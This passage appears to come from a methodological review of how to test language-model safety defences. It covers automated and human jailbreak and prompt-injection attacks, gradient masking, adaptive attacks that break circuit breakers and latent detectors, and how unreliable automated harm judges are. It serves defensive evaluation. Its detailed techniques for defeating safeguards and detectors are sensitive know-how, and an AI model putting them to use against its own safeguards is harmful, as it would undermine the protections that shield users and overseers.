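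The human results cover only the defences against prompt injection. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on each combination. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

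The participants didn't know which defences they faced, if any. The competition therefore didn't test the strongest kind of attacker, an expert with a full description of the defence, who might have needed less effort. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers these details, and that researchers spend time trying to break their own defences by hand before publishing.

### Why image classifiers had a standard test

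Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem some years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Many published defences against this failed as soon as somebody else attacked them.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the classifier's output scores. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under all four attacks.

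AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models tested. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the developers had used an attack that needed far more computation, and the results differed by 0.03 points.

Using four attacks exposed failures that the first alone would have missed. Against one model, the first attack left robust accuracy at 89%, while two of the others reduced it to zero. Attacks with similar average success rates may also succeed on different cases. For example, if two attacks each break 30 of 100 behaviours, and ten of those behaviours are the same, together they break 50.

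AutoAttack could be standard because the problem was well defined. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public ranking around it. The main test lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A change that small shouldn't alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same and a computer can check whether the attack worked.

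They also excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every image, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Each design would need its own attack.

A defended chatbot would usually break at least one of these rules, because it samples its words at random. An attacker can't change a word by 3%, the way they could a pixel, and text filters around the model may block gradients completely. There is also no natural limit on how far an attacker may change a request, and someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

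Even for images, AutoAttack is only a minimal test, according to Croce and Hein. RobustBench flags results that look unreliable and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, assembled new sets of attacks automatically and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. AutoAttack is still used, though. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it, citing its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks.

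### A candidate for language models

*Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attacker that might play the same role for language models. The attacker is a language model that sends prompts to the target. A judge scores the replies for harmfulness, and training makes the attacker more likely to produce prompts like the successful ones. This needs only text access, so the same method can attack any combination of model and filters.

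The June 2026 preprint describes the attack as "adaptive". A later version, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), changes this to "adapting". The distinction is useful because the attacker adjusts to the replies it gets, but nobody has studied the defence and designed an attack to exploit its weaknesses. The attack belongs somewhere between rungs 2 and 3.

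Limbach and colleagues trained it on 60 JailbreakBench behaviours and held out the other 40. In every main comparison, each attack had a limit of 512 replies per behaviour. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which an automated judge found at least one clearly harmful reply.

| Target | New attacker: training behaviours | Best other attack | New attacker: held-out behaviours | Best other attack |
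|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 73 | 73 | 80 | 72 |
| Circuit breakers | 62 | 32 | 72 | 25 |
| Circuit breakers with a detector | 35 | 13 | 57 | 20 |
| Latent adversarial training | 55 | 22 | 45 | 38 |

The new attacker was little or no better than the best existing one against the undefended model, but two to three times as successful against circuit breakers. Its success rate against circuit breakers was within about ten points of its rate against the undefended model, so rerouting gave little protection against it. Latent adversarial training gave more, especially on the held-out behaviours. In the same experiment, GCG, the white-box suffix attack, failed on every behaviour against circuit breakers, so a test that used only GCG would have reported an ASR of zero.

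Adding a detector to circuit breakers helped, but the detector reads the text of requests and replies, not activations. The result is therefore evidence about layered defences and can't show how well a probe would have worked. The attacker also never saw the detector's score, so rung 4 remains untested.

These figures are approximate. With 40 held-out behaviours, each one moves the result by 2.5 points. The equal budget of 512 replies leaves out those the attacker used while training on the other 60 behaviours, which should count even though training happens only once. The attacker also learned from the same automated judge that scored it. When Limbach and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the estimated success rate fell, most of all for circuit breakers, but the new attacker still did better than the method it was built on.

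The attack by Limbach and colleagues is a strong candidate for rung 2, and the promised release of code and trained models would let others run it in the same way. It isn't yet equivalent to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers before recommending it as a standard, while Limbach and colleagues tried their attack on three defences that retrain the model, one added detector and one commercial service. Their attack is also a single method, whereas AutoAttack was strong partly because it combined different methods.

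In published tests of circuit breakers, the attack success rate rises as the attacker gets more freedom. On Llama 3 8B, it was 1.2% for plain requests, about 41% for CodeAttacker, and 62% or 72% for an attacker that learns from replies. It reached 100% when the attacker also knew the defence's design. The studies used different behaviours and judges, so the size of each increase means little, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

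### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker with ample computing power because they want to learn whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage, as with good encryption, but they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

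Others think this sets the wrong standard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's default setting is unrealistically strong, since it alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. A similar argument could be made about chatbots, since most people who misuse them have not read the relevant paper and don't have a computing cluster, and a defence that stops those people prevents real harm.

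Companies can also limit how often an attacker can try. Limbach and colleagues had a research grant for this kind of testing, but OpenAI still suspended their account during preliminary experiments, so attackers without such a grant are unlikely to be treated more leniently.

An attacker can do most of the preparation on a model other than the target. Limbach and colleagues trained one version of their attacker on an open model and used it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider runs its own filter. According to an automated judge, it succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours within 128 attempts, slightly more than a version trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself. Transfer was much worse when one model was far more robust than the other.

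The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. Their own results for PIGuard, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the AI agent, support both positions.

| Measure | No defence | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of a static attack | 30% | 0% |
| ASR of automated search, within 800 queries | 100% | 71% |
| Median queries to the first success | 13 | 46 |
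| Ordinary tasks completed | 74% | 39% |

PIGuard does not withstand a determined attacker, but these results support the claim that it stops a copied attack and makes a new one take more effort to find. The median understates that extra effort because it leaves out searches that never succeeded. However, the agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, which few companies would accept.

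Measuring how much effort an attack takes is harder with human attackers. In the competition, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. Against another version, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. This rise probably happened because different people took part or some of them submitted more often, not because the filter made the model easier to attack. That is a reason to distrust the MELON figure as well.

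The disagreement is much easier to handle once each side states its threat model. The two claims about the probe could both be true, and each can be tested separately.

| Part of the threat model (invented example) | "Withstands determined attackers" | "Deters casual misuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The full design, and the probe's score for every attempt | None |
| Access | White-box | Text only; the account closes after ten flagged requests |
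| Budget per behaviour | 500 steps of 512 queries, and 90 minutes of expert time | 100 replies, or fewer if the account closes |
| Attacks | All five rungs | Rungs 1 and 2, text-only attacks |
| The claim fails if | The ASR is above 10% | The ASR is above 5% |

A company that makes only the second claim shouldn't call its probe "robust" without qualification. It should also allow for copying, since an expert may publish a working attack that casual users can then use. A tester can measure this by resending the attacks that succeeded on the upper rungs, unchanged, from new accounts. If they still work for requests the expert didn't have in mind, deterrence may not last long after the first leak.

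### Fixing the budget and the stopping rule

Settling the budget before seeing any results can keep testers from choosing a stopping point that favours the outcome they want. Otherwise, a tester who hopes the defence will hold may be tempted to stop while the ASR is still low, and one who hopes to break it may keep going until something works.

Equal budgets also make comparisons between attacks fairer. In Limbach and colleagues' experiment on an undefended Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR broke 60% of the training behaviours at its usual settings and 83% with 512 replies. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sets a query budget for each category of attack and divides it evenly among an attack's variants, so that an attack with many variants doesn't get extra attempts.

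The number of replies is a convenient limit on an attack, but the plan should also limit computing time, the hours that people spend tuning the attack, and the number of versions they may try. They should tune it on behaviours that are not in the test set. When tuning ends, the tester freezes the attack, just as the developer froze the defence, and runs it on the test behaviours.

For each behaviour, the attack stops when a reply meets the agreed standard for success or the budget runs out. A lack of recent progress is a poor reason to stop. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stalled after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that running several searches in parallel would have used the remaining queries better. A tester with 800 queries might therefore plan four separate searches of 200 each.

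A tester can also stop once the results refute the developer's claim. If the developer claims an ASR of at most 10% on a set of 100 behaviours, the eleventh confirmed success refutes the claim for that set. Stopping there saves money, but the tester should then report "at least 11%", because attacks on the remaining behaviours might also have succeeded.

A defence that survives the whole attack budget might still fail against a larger one, so it helps to plot the ASR against the number of attempts. If the curve is still climbing at the last attempt, an attacker with a slightly larger budget would have done better. The tester should state in the plan beforehand whether, in that case, they will extend the budget for every defence in the comparison or report the final ASR as a lower limit.

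## Checking that an attack failed because the defence worked

A tester can set a generous budget, follow the stopping rule and still report a low ASR for the wrong reason. Some defences leave nearly all the successful attacks in place and only stop one search method from finding them. The ASR then rises when someone uses a different search method.

### How a defence can block the search

Many attacks search by following a gradient. The attacker first expresses the goal as a loss, a number that gets lower as the attack gets closer to succeeding. The gradient gives, for each number the attacker can change, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

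The two-number probe from the first section, with weights (1, −0.5), shows how a defence can disrupt this. The gradient of its score is (1, −0.5) everywhere, so lowering the first number or raising the second reduces the score. The harmful request at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.4, and an attacker who follows the gradient crosses the boundary by moving the activation about 0.36.

Now suppose the developer adds a final step that turns the score into 1 for "flagged" or 0 for "passed". A tiny change to the activation no longer changes the output, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the search never leaves its starting point. The tester records a failed attack, although the boundary is still 0.36 away. An attacker who notices the extra step can skip it and use the original score.

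Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes the effect unavoidable. The paper identifies three causes. A step like the one above can make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. A random step can change the gradient each time it is computed. A very long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it too large to use.

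### The record with image classifiers

The closest precedent for latent-space detectors is detectors meant to spot images altered by an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these, from seven papers, and evaded them all. Against attacks tailored to the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

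Two of the ten detectors were trained on examples of attacks. They caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. Tailored attacks always succeeded against both, and on average had to change the image only 10% to 13% more than without a detector. Carlini and Wagner also found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

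Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh, with a 45% success rate against it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented, without distinguishing the partial case. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

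By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had claimed. They needed no new attack techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

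They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the results can't be used to estimate how many defences fail in general. But they made the selection before attacking and published every result, so the study is good evidence that a developer's own adaptive test can miss a serious weakness. The later study of 12 language-model defences found the same.

### Six checks

Several of these checks come from Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs, and Tramèr and colleagues' case studies support others. The learning rate in the fifth check sets the size of each step in the search. A restart is a fresh search from a new starting point.

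| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. The attack succeeds on the undefended model | The attack is too weak or has a bug, so its failure against the defence is uninformative |
| 2. More steps or attempts never lower the success rate | The search gets stuck or overshoots, or the tester discards successes from earlier steps |
| 3. An attacker with more access does at least as well as one with less | Something is misleading the better-equipped attacker, often a useless gradient |
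| 4. An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds about 100% of the time | The search is probably missing attacks that exist |
| 5. Results hold across learning rates, starting points and restarts | The ASR depends on the attacker's settings as well as on the defence |
| 6. The loss falls during the search, and successes rise as it falls | If the loss doesn't fall, the search isn't working; if it falls without more successes, the attack has the wrong goal |

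The third check works because an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run a text-only attack. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers' white-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy. Images made to fool a different model, with no access to the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack had therefore missed many images that could fool the classifier, and a better one reduced accuracy to 30%. A model given the same adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy under attack, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

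Circuit breakers show the same warning sign. Limbach and colleagues' text-only attacker did far better against them than GCG, a white-box attack. A tester who sees this should first check that both attacks had similar budgets. Whatever the cause, the tester should report the higher success rate for the attacker with more access.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defences in the 2020 study, is an example of the sixth check. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones are kept. The developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and claimed 50.0% accuracy for their better version. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack for 400 steps, but the loss jumped about without reliably falling, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies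 of the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The fifth check matters even when an attack doesn't use gradients. Another of the 13 defences used so much randomness that it misclassified 5% to 10% of ordinary images on any one try. Resubmitting the same image enough times would eventually produce a wrong answer, but a test that allowed only one try per image would not have revealed this.

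### The embedding attack on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' embedding attack rarely succeeded against their rerouted models, even though it could change the input embeddings without limit. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought this suspicious because such attacks usually reach a 100% success rate in other fields. They changed the attack in three ways and ran it again with the original evaluation script.

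| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, model without rerouting | 92.1 | 80.4 |
| Original attack, rerouted model | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point, rerouted model | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with several outputs scored per request | 100 | 100 |

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The original attack took larger steps where the gradient was larger, and its results were very sensitive to the learning rate. Schwinn and Geisler kept the learning rate but used only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number moved by the same amount. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated character. For the last row, they had the model write a reply after every five steps, up to 20 replies per request, and counted a success if any reply was harmful. They didn't tune any of these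 changes.

The fourth check would have exposed the problem, but the first would not, because the original attack succeeded on most requests to the undefended models. A success rate below 100% on a rerouted model is ambiguous, because the training was meant to remove the model's ability to give harmful answers, and if it did, no input could produce them. The undefended Llama 3 had no such training, yet the same attack reached only 80.4% on it, so the attack was evidently too weak even without rerouting.

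The third check also failed, on two models. Two text-only attacks did better than the embedding attack on the rerouted Mistral, and prefilling the answer did better than it on the undefended Llama 3. The original paper reported all of these results, so a reader could have spotted the problem without running any experiments.

A low loss could have falsely reassured a tester that the attack was working. The loss rewarded a particular opening to the reply, and Schwinn and Geisler saw models write that opening correctly and then continue with the meaningless character from the attack's starting point. The loss was therefore low even though the reply contained no harmful answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because an attack could minimise it perfectly and still fail. A tester can catch this by reading some of the replies with the lowest loss.

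The rise to 100% reflects both a better attack and more chances to succeed. If the original attack's 15.7% success rate had applied independently to each of 20 replies, at least one would have succeeded 97% of the time. Real replies to the same request aren't independent, so 97% is too high, but it shows how much the counting rule can matter. Schwinn and Geisler didn't try the old optimiser with 20 replies, so the third row of the table is the clearest evidence that the original search was weak. The last row shows that the defence could be broken on every request in the test.

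### What this means for open and closed models

Schwinn and Geisler agree with Zou and colleagues that embedding attacks are unrealistic against closed models, and present theirs mainly as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. They also stress that the weakness isn't unique to models with circuit breakers, since the same procedure reached a 100% success rate on three models without them.

The result means that developers of open-weight models can't rely on rerouting to keep harmful answers from people who have the weights. Rerouting may still give some protection, but the test can't measure it because attack success is 100% on both defended and undefended models. Schwinn and Geisler also don't report how their middle version does without rerouting. Counting the steps or replies needed for the first success on each model would show whether rerouting makes the attacker work harder.

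For closed models, the result is evidence against the explanation of why rerouting works, because the training had not removed the models' ability to write the harmful answers. It provides little evidence of how often a customer could get those answers, which only text attacks can measure. The later study, in which a text attack succeeded on every behaviour, is much stronger evidence against using circuit breakers alone on a hosted service.

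### Disturbing the activations directly

A text attack tests both whether the model can still be pushed into a harmful answer and whether a search can find words that push it there. A tester can separate these questions by changing the activations directly instead of the input.

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a disturbance to the activations at one layer before the model chooses each token. The disturbance is either random or in a direction set by a gradient. The 2025 preprint, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, reports tests with 100 AdvBench requests at every intermediate layer of 12 open models. These are the success rates on three of the models.

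| Model | Random, best layer | Gradient-guided, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient-guided, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |

In the "any layer" columns, a request counts as broken if the disturbance worked on at least one layer. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so each request got 28 tries. The "best layer" columns use the same layer for all requests and are easier to compare with an ordinary ASR.

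Random disturbances are a useful first test because they need no gradient, so a defence can't stop them by masking gradients. But they can badly understate the danger. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they succeeded half as often as gradient-guided disturbances. On the base model, which has had no safety training, random disturbances did better by five percentage points on 100 requests. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the gradient-guided version, which computes its direction in a single step, needs a longer search.

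Gu and colleagues rescale each disturbance to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it disturbs. This makes the disturbance exactly as long as the activation, and a random disturbance of that length typically turns the activation by about 45 degrees, so it is debatable whether the disturbances are small, as the paper calls them. A model that stops refusing under a disturbance of this size may still refuse under a smaller one, so a tester should plot the success rate against the size of the disturbance. The fourth check needs care here because a very large disturbance can make the model produce gibberish, so the success rate may rise and then fall as the size increases.

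An attack can also fail because it targets the wrong layer. Gu and colleagues trained models to resist random disturbances and then searched every layer again. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the most vulnerable layer before training was the 14th, where the attack succeeded 36% of the time. After training it was the 19th, where the attack succeeded 13% of the time. Retesting only the 14th layer would have exaggerated the improvement. The test used the same kind of random disturbance as the training, so it doesn't show how well the trained models would resist the gradient-guided version.

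This is a reason to re-examine Zou and colleagues' own attack on activations, which rarely succeeded against their rerouted models. They used one fixed strength for each model and the same ten layers for all of them. The low success rates may reflect a real improvement, or retraining may have changed which layers and strength work best for the attack. Repeating the attack over a range of layers and strengths would help to show which.

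If a direct disturbance succeeds where text attacks fail, the model can still produce the harmful answer, but there may be no text that leads to it. If the disturbance fails at every layer and over a wide range of sizes, while succeeding on the undefended model, the defence has passed a demanding test. When the defence is a detector, the tester should disturb a layer before the one the detector reads, because the detector can't register a disturbance added later.

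### Detectors with steps that have no useful gradient

Many latent-space detectors contain a step that unintentionally blocks gradients. For example, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours, and a ranking stays the same under small changes, then jumps. Other detectors apply a threshold or add random noise. The image-classifier studies suggest remedies to try, starting with the simplest, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

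1. Look for a usable score before the awkward step and attack that. One of the 13 defences ended with two operations that cancel each other out in theory, but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them broke the defence.
2. Replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keep the real step when running the detector. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 might become a ramp. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for both purposes worked far less well or not at all. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps.
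3. If the step is random, average the gradient over several runs. Ten runs were enough for one of the defences from 2018. The developers of another had dismissed averaging over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did it, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.
4. If none of this helps, use an attack that needs only the detector's score or its verdict. Such attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

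Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim that a defence stops half of all attacks.

An attack can fail despite a working gradient if it optimises the wrong objective. One detector in the 2020 study added random noise to an image and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. Its developers averaged over the noise in their adaptive test and still reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found no obvious warning signs in the published results, but they worked out from the detector's formula that it reacted both to images whose classification was easily changed by noise and to images the classifier was unusually sure about. The developers' attack had made its images less sensitive to noise, but it had also made the classifier even more sure about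 them.

Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for scores like those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none when they also averaged over the noise. A tester can start the same way with a new latent-space detector, by working out what it measures and comparing those measurements for failed attacks and ordinary requests. If the failed attacks all differ from ordinary requests in the same way, the next version of the attack should try to remove that difference.

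## Judging responses and counting successes

An attack that makes 512 attempts at each of 100 behaviours produces 51,200 replies. Someone has to decide which of these are harmful and turn the decisions into a single percentage. The same attack on the same model can score 96% or 3%, depending on who or what judges the replies.

### From replies to a success rate

For n behaviours with up to K attempts at each,

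ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

where s is 1 for a behaviour if at least one of its K replies counts as a success, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 behaviours get ten attempts each, and that 30 of them yield one harmful reply apiece. Only 3% of the replies are harmful, but the ASR is 30%.

If each attempt at a behaviour succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

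With p = 1% and K = 90, the formula gives about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show how much the budget matters. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p never changes, but neither is true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

The formula also applies to only one behaviour at a time, so using an average p can give a badly misleading result. If p is 10% for ten of 100 behaviours and zero for the other 90, the average is 1%. With that average, the formula gives an ASR of about 60% after 90 attempts, but the actual ASR is about 10%. Running all the attempts and plotting the result is safer than extrapolating from a few.

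A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have an ASR of 39.5% after 50 attempts per behaviour and over 99% after 512. A judge that looks accurate on single replies can therefore be useless for scoring a long attack.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They scored the replies in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third uses Qwen3 30B with the scoring instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives the ASR across the three models,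 in per cent.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
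| AutoDAN (evolved jailbreaks) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't answer the request.

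The three judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while Qwen3 gave it 37.3%, but for translation the classifier gave the higher rate. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge is wrong, or whether the two are using different definitions of success. The comparison is also weakened because the classifier saw only one reply per request, chosen by another model, and because Qwen3 helped write the persuasion prompts and guide PAIR before scoring both attacks.

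The number of attempts can also change how attacks rank. On Vicuna, rewriting beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% at the original settings. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five replies per request, DeepInception beat rewriting by 66% to 16%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

### The StrongREJECT score

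Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed their scoring method to measure how useful a reply would be to the attacker. A judge model reads the request and the reply, and decides whether the reply is a refusal. It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific the reply is and how convincing. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, which gives

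score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores zero whatever its ratings, and so does gibberish that gets the lowest rating on both scales. To turn scores into an ASR, Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. An average score is a different measure. If every reply scores 0.4, the average is 0.4 and the ASR is zero.

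Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores for 1,361 replies with the median of five people's ratings of each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT and 0.013 for HarmBench's classifier. In their tests, jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer also tended to make their answers worse. This helps explain keyword matching's large error, since a judge that looks only for refusals can't detect the loss of quality.

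That test used GPT-4o mini as the judge model, and the result may not hold for another model given the same instructions. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) tried the instructions with three smaller models on human-labelled replies from the same benchmark. The models' average errors were between 0.24 and 0.39, compared with 0.077 in the original test. Two of them gave substantial scores even to plain refusals.

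### Sending the same request 100 times

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. They left the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at their software's default. When they had sent each request only once, all three judges had recorded an ASR of zero. With 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria. One of the researchers read the replies and put the true figure at about 42%, but this check was informal and had no written criteria.

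Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. But if the informal estimate is roughly right, most of the 50% were real successes, and a model that refuses a request once may well answer it if asked repeatedly. An attack that makes 100 attempts should therefore be compared with a baseline of making the plain request 100 times. Otherwise a tester could credit the jailbreak with successes that came from asking again.

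### How accurate are automated judges?

The most pessimistic evidence comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They argue that researchers usually validate judges on replies unlike those that attacks produce, and they describe three ways in which the replies can differ, which they call distribution shifts:

- Attack shift: an attack can distort the model's writing as well as its willingness to answer.
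- Model shift: a judge validated on one model's replies may have to score those of another model with a different style.
- Data shift: some harms are harder to recognise than others, as subtle propaganda is harder than explicit violence.

The researchers attacked four open models with plain requests and four established attacks, using 100 HarmBench behaviours. People rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid to have 4,272 more labelled, for a total of 6,642. The paper also gives the total as 6,442, which doesn't match the two batches. People rated 1,437 of the replies harmful, which is 22% of the total, although the paper prints 78%.

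Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3. They used 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

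These figures describe a set of replies that were unusually hard to judge. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's trained scorer had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, but the audit therefore can't show how many harmful replies the scorer missed.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much more favourable results on two other human-labelled collections. On the first, which includes refusals, StrongREJECT's criteria classified 89.5% of replies correctly and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. On the second, which leaves out refusals, StrongREJECT classified 93.0% correctly. That is far better than chance, although a judge that called every reply in the second collection a failure would have scored 78%.

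HarmBench's classifier did well in one study and badly in the other, so its accuracy evidently depends on the replies it scores. Testers can't rely on an accuracy figure from another paper and need to check the judge on replies from the defended model they are testing.

The choice of judge model can change the ASR even when the instructions stay the same. Davis and colleagues ran an improved version of GCG against Qwen2 7B and asked the judge only whether the reply complied with the request. The ASR was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. Each judge was also part of a separate run of the attack, so the two may not have scored the same replies.

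Their alternative has a model guess the request from the reply alone, then checks whether the guess matches the real request better than a set of decoys does. This narrowed the range from 82 percentage points to 12. The method rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it missed many harmful replies that revealed too little about the request.

### Correcting the rate

If people have checked a sample of the flagged replies, the tester can correct the ASR for false alarms:

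corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

Precision here is the share of attacks the judge counts as successful that people confirm. Multiplying the reported ASR by precision corrects it, so an ASR of 40% with a precision of 50% becomes 20%. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

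The correction can only lower the ASR, so it does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. It would label about 53% of the replies harmful, and the correction lowers this to 44%, close to the human figure. Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to act as a judge, had a precision of 94.0% but a recall of only 17.4%. It would label about 8% harmful, and the correction barely changes that figure. A tester who knows the recall can also divide by it, although the result is unreliable when recall is this low.

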